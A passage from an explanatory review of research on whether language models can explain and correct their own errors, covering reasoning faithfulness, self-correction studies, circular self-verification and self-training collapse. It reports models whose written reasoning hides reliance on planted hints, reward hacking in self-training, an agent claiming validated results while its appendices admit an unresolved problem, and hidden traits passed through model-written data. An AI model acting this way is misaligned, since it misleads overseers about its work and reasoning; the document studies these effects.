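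The researchers collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. The models improved a lot, even on kinds of prompts not seen in training. To check for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The improvement evidently came from the examples, which taught any model trained on them how the target behaves.

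Training models to give explanations in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to explain their verdicts on texts by giving the smallest edit that would change each verdict. Larger models succeeded much more often. These explanations are easier to check because anyone can make the edit, so they can be useful even if the model has no special access to its own workings.

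### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This could make later explanations unnecessary only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B, and checking whether the model follows the hint and mentions doing so. According to earlier work cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a similar result, in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option they had picked.

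Another test is to damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that models often give the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or insert errors, and takes this as a sign that the answer didn't depend on the written steps. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model might use its written steps when they are there and reach the same answer another way when they are missing. Even so, the result means the written steps can't be the whole explanation.

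Some of the evidence is more positive. The research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. It also includes cases where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This fits the earlier finding that written reasoning can lose its influence on the answer during training on tasks the model can solve without it. A wrongly recalled date may leave no trace in the written steps, while a slip in a long calculation may well be visible there, but then an outside reader can find it too.

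### From planted states to natural errors

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model three tools that translate activations into words or labeled features. These tools had helped to uncover behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but they didn't help to predict the causes of natural ones. A trained-in quirk often shows up as a concept that has no place in the conversation, while the cause of a natural error usually belongs there, like the word "max" in the prompt of the code example. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behavior.

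The misprinted date is probably a hard case for the same reason. If the model learned 1932 thoroughly, it recalls the date in the ordinary way. Ashuach and colleagues cite work in which the internal states behind such errors looked the same as those behind correct answers, so a mechanism that responds to unusual activations would miss these errors.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests where access to earlier states might help. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. It apparently checked the word against its earlier state. Such a check could conceivably catch a slip in which a model had 1923 in its activations but wrote 1932. If the model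 had wrongly recalled the date as 1932, the check would miss the error because the written date would match the earlier state.

Models can sometimes locate an injected disturbance as well as notice it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to identify which of ten words in the prompt had received the injection, and all three beat the 10% expected from guessing. But the place where something unusual happened is not necessarily the source of an error.

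The prompt in these experiments also describes what the model should look for. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognized the concept. A user who asks why an answer was wrong can't give a better clue, because the user doesn't know the cause. Training might help. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a small trained addition to Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in the training, without adding false alarms. No comparable result exists for the causes of natural errors.

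A model can still investigate its own mistakes from the outside. Karvonen and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, run their prompt-editing experiments on itself. Its successful investigations cost less than a tenth as much as using Claude Opus. The method requires rerunning the model, but not access to its activations, so any other capable model could have investigated Qwen in the same way.

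## Self-correction: when a second look helps

A model that can't explain a mistake may still be able to fix it. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information. Users ask for this when they tell a chatbot to check its work, and developers can build the same request into an agent as a review step. Whether the review helps depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

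### Repairs and spoiled answers

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

net gain = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose a review corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 16 points and loses 3, so it ends 13 points higher. A model that starts at 90% has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose, so it gains 4 points, loses 4.5, and ends half a point lower.

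Setting the net gain to zero gives the accuracy above which a review does harm:

break-even accuracy = r / (r + s)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. The small memory assistant in the MemDoctor study started well below its break-even accuracy of about 85%, so the review made it more accurate. A model that starts at 99% accuracy improves only if the review corrects wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

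A repair rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a review is worth having. If a test sends only wrong answers to review, s is zero and accuracy can't fall, so even random guessing will look like self-correction.

### The early negative result

Some early reports of successful self-correction had this problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed it out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and ran the experiments both ways. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with its own feedback in view, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers followed the earlier studies and stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

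| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options each, so guessing again on the wrong answers could produce most of the rise from 75.8% to 89.7%. Someone who knew which answers were wrong, and twice picked at random among the options not yet tried, would find the right one half the time and reach about 88%.

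Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics questions, and when it did change an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The sharp drop in accuracy on the common-sense test probably has another cause. The wrong options there tend to look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may lead it to switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-correction fails mainly because models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct.

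The size of the loss depended on the model and the wording of the request. After one round of review, Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one wording and to 58.0% with another. GPT-4 Turbo lost 0.5 to 3.5 points on 200 questions, a net loss of one to seven correct answers. The evidence that review did harm is therefore strong for the weaker models of 2023 but limited for the best one, though no wording produced a gain.

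A second look also takes extra computation, which a developer could use in other ways. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers over two rounds, they produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0% in mathematics, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Review can also appear to help because the first instruction was incomplete. In an earlier study, review had raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%, but the request for feedback stated the requirements more fully than the original instruction had. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original instruction, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

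### What training changed

These models had no training in correcting themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving on its own first attempt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, which the paper calls the first significantly positive gain from intrinsic self-correction. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, a figure that fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

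The training examples also had to be the model's own. A simpler method, fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers, worked nearly as well for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs. But it made the model worse at correcting its own programs than it had been without training.

Models trained to reason at length before answering often write down an answer, write that they should check it, and continue reasoning. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of this checking. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

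More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures are from October 2025 and may not hold for newer models. A good reviewer would also have left many answers unchanged, because most first answers to the easier problems were right. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that reflection added little, but it is still an improvement on the models of 2023, whose accuracy fell when they reviewed their answers.

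Kang and colleagues then asked why training on solutions full of reflection improves a model. They cut these solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version with the same number of tokens. Training on the longest version led to accuracy about 4 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. However, the measure doesn't count errors that a model fixes before its first answer as corrections. If a model writes a wrong product in line 5 and fixes it in line 6, before giving any answer, the fix is counted as part of a better first answer.

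More rounds of review don't reliably help either. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini reflected on their answers up to ten times. Accuracy usually leveled off after a few rounds, and on one set of questions GPT-4o mini's score moved up and down without improving. Neither model has the training in long reasoning described above.

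### The same error from another speaker

A model that leaves an error alone may not know the right answer, or it may know it and fail to object. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the error stood at the start of the model's own reply, for instance the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words were part of the user's message. Tsui then calculated

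blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Models that readily corrected an error from a user often left the same error uncorrected in their own replies. A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

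Tsui had planted those errors, rather than using ones the models had made. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as a user's text, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they demonstrably could have caught that share. They may have missed the rest because they lacked knowledge, or because of a weakness that changing the speaker doesn't remove. The 64.5% figure shows that the speaker matters a great deal under controlled conditions, but it doesn't estimate how many of its own mistakes a model overlooks.

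Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In common sets of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two sets of solutions written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets shrank its blind spot by 76%, and models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. This supports the suspicion that reasoning models do much of their correcting before they reach a first answer.

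Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average, without training. But every item in the test contained an error, so this result can't show how often the word turns a right answer into a wrong one. A developer would also need to know that to decide whether the word is worth adding in general.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* made a similar comparison with agents. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's reasoning and told the agent to audit its work. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks each. In 10 of the 12, at least one label significantly raised how often the agent identified the claim as wrong, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

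Repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning added only about 7 points for the one model tested this way, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. Warning the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help and may have made things worse. The paper's explanation is that models have learned to dispute statements from others but haven't learned to single out and reject one of their own.

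A model can answer correctly without pointing out the error. The researchers graded final answers for two of the models. Without any relabeling, these models gave the right final answer in 77% and 70% of tasks, because they often recalculated the value without mentioning the false one. Relabeling changed final accuracy by between −13 and +17 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with 30 tasks, only a large change could have been. For Llama 3.3 70B, moving the claim to memory raised explicit corrections from 0% to 87%, while right final answers fell from 21 tasks to 17.

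An explicit correction is still useful to a person reading the log to find out where the run went wrong. But the researchers knew which claim to copy because they had planted it. To use the trick on a real mistake, an agent would first have to find the mistake, and by then it would have little need for the trick. The effect also depends on the instructions. When the agent's memory held a false claim, adding one sentence telling it to trust its memory without checking raised the rate at which it adopted the claim from 3% to 70%.

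### Going back to the faulty step

Tyen and colleagues found that models could often repair a solution once they knew where the mistake was, but were poor at finding it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that this is partly because of how solutions are laid out. Their method, Thought-ICS, has a model write a solution as separate paragraphs, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer fails a check, the model names the first faulty step and restarts from there, up to ten times. This resembles the group's work on training, except that the model's parameters stay the same.

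They first used the answer key to check the models' answers. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Because the models kept every right answer and got up to ten more tries at each wrong one, these gains are weak evidence of how well self-correction works in ordinary use, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave.

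A more informative comparison kept the same key but replaced the numbered steps with ordinary running text, so the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. The numbered steps led to 34% more corrections. Much of this advantage may be mechanical. The software couldn't use 27% of the quotations, often because they didn't match the text, but it failed to get a usable step number in fewer than 1% of cases. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, when both methods gave a usable location, the model pointed to a place after the error in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without them.

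Restarts before the first error succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts after it. Late restarts had also done worse in training. Some of this difference may arise because problems with obvious errors are also easier to solve. In addition, three Claude models judged where the first error was, and they were unanimous in 68% of cases.

Models in ordinary use have no answer key, so Samanta and colleagues also had each model check its own answers. Self-checking corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. The formula above gives a break-even accuracy of about 73% for these rates. The models started at about 50% on average, so self-checking improved their accuracy. A model that started at 90% with the same rates would have lost 2.4 percentage points.

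Repeated checking made the models worse at identifying right answers. An answer that passes a check is not checked again, so the only right answers left are ones the model has already rejected. Each further round gives the model another chance to replace them with wrong ones.

In a refined version, the model checked its solution by writing questions about the facts and calculations in it, answering them without seeing the solution, and comparing those answers with the solution. It also passed its criticisms on to the next attempt. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points for Llama 70B and 3.7 for Qwen 32B. The four smallest models gained at most 1.9 points, and one became slightly less accurate.

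In the answer-key experiments, the researchers also had each model solve every problem ten times and took the most common answer. They report that this vote raised the same two models' accuracy by 5.7 and 5.6 points, more than self-correction did. The comparison is rough because the runs were separate, and the vote probably took somewhat more computation. Still, finding and repairing their own errors doesn't seem to have helped the models more than solving the problems again several times.

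The two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, gained far more, at 15.9 and 22.2 points. OpenAI trained them to reason before they answer, but the researchers left this phase empty for the solutions so that all the steps would be visible. The larger model therefore began at only 28% on a set of competition mathematics problems and rose to 83%. Much of this gain may come from thinking that the model would normally have done before its first answer. A simpler method, in which the model criticized its solution and rewrote it from the beginning, reached 78%. Over all six sets, the larger model gained 2.4 points more by returning to the faulty step than by rewriting everything, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 5.0. For the GPT-OSS models, noticing a wrong answer seems to have mattered much more than finding the faulty step.

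### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

A better model has less to gain from a review simply because it makes fewer errors. Li makes a further claim, that the errors a stronger model still makes are harder for it to correct. Three models solved 500 of the more complex problems from a school mathematics test and then received a request to verify and correct the solutions they had got wrong:

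| Model | First-try accuracy | Errors | Corrected after one request | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 90 (60.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 114 (67.9%) |

The results after one request are weak evidence that DeepSeek differs from the other two models, because the 95% interval for its 5 out of 30 (6% to 35%) includes both of their rates. The results after three rounds are stronger evidence, because DeepSeek's interval (8% to 39%) lies entirely below the other two intervals.

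Li's explanation is that weak models mostly make arithmetic errors, which they can fix by checking again, while strong models misread the problem or choose a wrong approach. According to the paper, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may also misclassify its error. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also don't match any division of 30 errors, though they would fit 4, 3 and 2 errors out of 9.

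A simpler explanation is that the three models reviewed different problems. The 30 that DeepSeek got wrong were probably harder than the typical problem among the 168 that GPT-3.5 got wrong. A fair test would compare how often models correct errors on the same problems. Three models from three companies also can't show a trend with strength, since they differ in many other ways. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more, which suggests the opposite trend, although their measure also counts correct answers that became wrong on review.

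The experiment shows that a model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its errors when asked whether its solution was right, but corrected 29% when told to verify and fix the solution. It presumably solved the problem again and sometimes got a better result. Li also reports that all three models corrected fewer errors when told where they had located their own error. The paper's table shows this for only two of them, while DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

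DeepSeek's 5 corrections out of 500 problems would add one percentage point to its accuracy, but a review that also spoiled 5 of its 470 right answers, just over 1%, would cancel that gain. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether that would happen.

### Checks that share the mistake

A careful second look can still miss an error if it relies on the same wrong assumption. For instance, if the agent that compiled the bridge inspection list recalculates the bridge's age from the same wrong date, it gets 94 years again. Recalculating would catch a subtraction mistake, but it can't show that the date is wrong.

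A check that passes whether a date is right or wrong should not make anyone more confident in the date. If the date had an 80% chance of being right before the check, it still has an 80% chance afterwards. If the agent instead consults a source that would contradict a wrong date half the time and never contradicts a right one, a pass raises the chance to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89%.

In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that current agents make this mistake in scientific work, and named it circular self-verification. Their benchmark has 56 projects that physicists had carried out themselves. An agent receives a short brief like one a supervisor might give, does the research, and hands in numerical results and a paper. The best of 22 models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of its attempts.

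In a study by You and colleagues, physicists read the records of 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra to find out why it failed. They marked a lack of rigorous thinking in 48% of the failed attempts, more often than errors in physics or execution. This category covers both circular checks and methods that work only in limited cases, and the study gives no separate figure for circular checks. The physicists also judged that nine attempts had failed only because the tests or grading were faulty.

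In one quantum machine learning project, the agent did not use the circuit model the brief required, and its checks reused its own assumptions. In another project, on predicting a chemical system's behavior, one attempt tested its results with the same model that had produced them. An independent calculation could have exposed the error, so these are failures of method rather than results of a formal limit on self-checking.

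The agent sometimes had contrary evidence and set it aside. Early in a project on how ladder-shaped polymers scatter radiation, it adopted a wrong sign rule. In all three attempts, it adjusted other parameters rather than change the rule. It claimed in the papers it submitted that the results had been validated, but described the problem as unresolved in the appendices.

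## Systems trained on their own outputs

When a model approves a wrong answer, the harm may end there, but it can last much longer if a developer then trains the model on that answer. Self-training means training a model on outputs, labels or rewards that it produced itself. Developers use it because correct answers are expensive to collect, and perhaps nobody knows the answers to the hardest questions.

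One common method trains a model on its own majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. But suppose the model dates a bridge to 1932 in seven tries out of ten and to 1923 in the other three. Training then makes 1932 more common, and at the next vote nine tries out of ten may agree on it. Agreement among separate attempts is normally evidence for an answer, but here it grew only because of the training, which added no new information about the bridge.

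### A vote among three answers

A toy model shows how this works. Suppose a system answers a question correctly with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer it might give instead. It tries three times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The label is right if all three tries are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Suppose also that retraining makes the system right exactly as often as the label was. Then

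new p = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

| Round | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

At exactly 0.5, nothing changes. Above or below 0.5, the system moves toward the answer it was already more likely to give, equally fast whether that answer is right or wrong.

Average accuracy can rise while a system trained on its own outputs gets worse at harder questions. Suppose that before training, a system has a 70% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of 40 harder ones, for an average accuracy of 54%. After training, the average is about 60%, but the system almost never answers the 40 harder questions correctly.

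The toy model leaves out a lot. Real questions have many possible wrong answers, so a right answer that appears in 40% of tries can win the vote if the wrong ones are scattered. Real training uses more than three tries and moves only part of the way toward the label each time. The biggest omission is the interaction between questions. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one changes its answers to others.

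He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a vote among many answers. Let q be the probability of the majority answer. If training on one vote ran to completion, the new value q′ would satisfy

q′ / (1 − q′) = e^(1/β) × q / (1 − q)

where β sets how strongly training penalizes any departure from the previous version of the model. If e^(1/β) is 2, for example, the odds double each time, and q goes from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.86. Real steps cover only part of this distance. But as long as each step raises q and the majority answer stays the same, q approaches 1. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

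### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters by voting instead of using true answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on others. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with all three sets. With two of them, the peak was about as high as when training used true answers. With the third and hardest set, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply.

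Agreement among the answers rose suddenly just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. When all 32 answers to a problem match, all 32 earn the full reward, so repeating one answer maximizes the reward. This failure differs from the one in the toy model, where the system reinforces a separate mistake on each question.

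The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model, also trained by voting. Asked how much sugar a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a physics problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward.

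He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different rewards, all based on a small model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. They varied four training settings, and nearly every combination ended in decline. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The symptoms depended on the reward. When the reward was the total probability of an answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

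They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was right and only increased the model's confidence in it.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report that majority voting picks the wrong answer much more often as problems get harder. This is a problem for self-training, because hard problems are the most likely to lack known correct answers.

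Wrong votes also seem to drive the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three models by voting and saw the usual rise and fall. Training stayed stable when they used the true answers to exclude problems where the vote was wrong. This is close to a counterfactual test of what causes the collapse, but besides scattered mistakes, it also removes nearly all reward for giving the same answer to every problem, since that answer is almost always wrong.

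### When wrong votes cancel out

Voting sometimes works better than this evidence suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because each training step adds up the gradients from many problems into a single change to the shared parameters. They estimate that, in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label for one problem therefore has little effect on the model's answer to it. The effect of the wrong labels in a batch depends mainly on whether they push the model in a common direction.

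A larger batch solves the problem of wrong labels only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose 100 problems each push the model one unit in a useful direction, and 30 of them have wrong labels that also push it three units sideways. If the sideways pushes point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about 3 × √30, or 16 units, against 100 useful ones. If they all point the same way, they add up to 90. With 10,000 problems and the same share of wrong labels, the random pushes total about 164 units against 10,000 useful ones, while pushes in the same direction total 9,000.

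Wilson and colleagues compared the update from voting with the update from true answers in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured agreement in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, and corrected for chance differences between batches. For all five models, the result was 1 within the margin of error. They then took the rewards based on true answers for one model and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule about length:

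| Source of the rewards | Rewards that were wrong | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, so it pushed the model toward short answers on every problem. At the same error rate, this did far more damage than random mistakes. Random mistakes still weaken the update. If a share ε of the rewards is reversed, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its full size, so reversing 30% of the rewards leaves only 40% of it.

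Shared parameters can even correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by voting and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the same model would change by chance. The toy model can't produce this result because its questions can't affect one another. On the full test of 500 problems, voting raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

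He and colleagues also saw improvement spread from one problem to another. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, each with a reward that mostly favored wrong answers. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But its answers to both had also become right in the earlier experiment, when it trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy cases.

These results are compatible with the reports of collapse because the training conditions were very different. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 steps of 256 problems each. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on the hardest set began after hundreds of steps of 16 problems each. Votes seem to be a good substitute for true answers in short runs with large, varied batches, provided the mistakes are specific to single problems. Long training, repeated problems, or a misconception that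 affects many questions makes them dangerous.

Giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error. Wilson and colleagues found a possible early sign of something similar. Over nine steps, the errors in the updates accumulated slightly faster than random errors would, so they partly shared a direction. Over hundreds of steps, that might be enough to start a collapse, but the researchers didn't follow a run that far.

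### Losing rare facts

Self-training can do harm even without votes or rewards. When developers train each new model on text from the previous one, quality tends to decline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calls this gradual decline model collapse and attributes it mainly to a loss of information about the real data. Shumailov and colleagues described the problem in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material in the data usually disappears first.

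Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one statement in 100 gives the bridge's correct date, and a model reproduces the statements in the same proportions. If the next model trains on 100 statements drawn from the first, the chance that none of them has the date is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the date is gone, no later model can recover it from the previous model's text. As with the unseen birthdays, no faulty training example caused the error.

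The usual reply is that developers don't have to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two policies for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the last, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations n:

test error = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the amount of noise in the data, d the number of input features and T the number of examples. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, each generation adds 0.1. If developers add the new data to the old instead, the error soon levels off. The paper concludes that collapse no longer occurs when models train on an accumulating mixture of real and synthetic data.

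That is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't make synthetic data harmless. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work reporting that a model trained on all the accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on the real data, because the synthetic share becomes too large. Keeping the original data also keeps its errors. If most of the original pages date the bridge to 1932, accumulation will preserve that misprint too.

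### Traits that the data don't show

Model-written data can also carry a trait that nobody can see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, in a prompt that it was obsessed with cats. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and the researchers fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning.

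Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Another group later found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may be less of a danger when developers train all of a model's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

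Where the effect occurs, neither reading the training data nor filtering it for words about cats will reveal the source of the trait. The developer could look for the source by training another student on numbers from the same teacher without the cat prompt and checking whether the preference disappears. This requires knowing which model wrote the data and under what instructions, which developers may not have recorded.

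### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' harmless but persistent habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. They found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

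The company began by comparing ChatGPT's personality settings. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. If the habit had come from an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across the settings. But the company had also instructed Nerdy to use playful language, so the comparison couldn't show whether the instructions or the training caused the habit.

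OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, call for goblins. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

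The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it did not by itself explain the mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the setting where training rewarded it.

Self-training probably helped spread the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Playful answers earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

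The evidence that the reward was the original source is good but indirect. OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without that reward. Perhaps the reward favored playful answers in general, and those answers tended to mention goblins. By GPT-5.5, removing the reward alone probably would not have ended the habit, because the fine-tuning examples could also pass it on.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training, never had that personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the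 mentions without changing the model's parameters.

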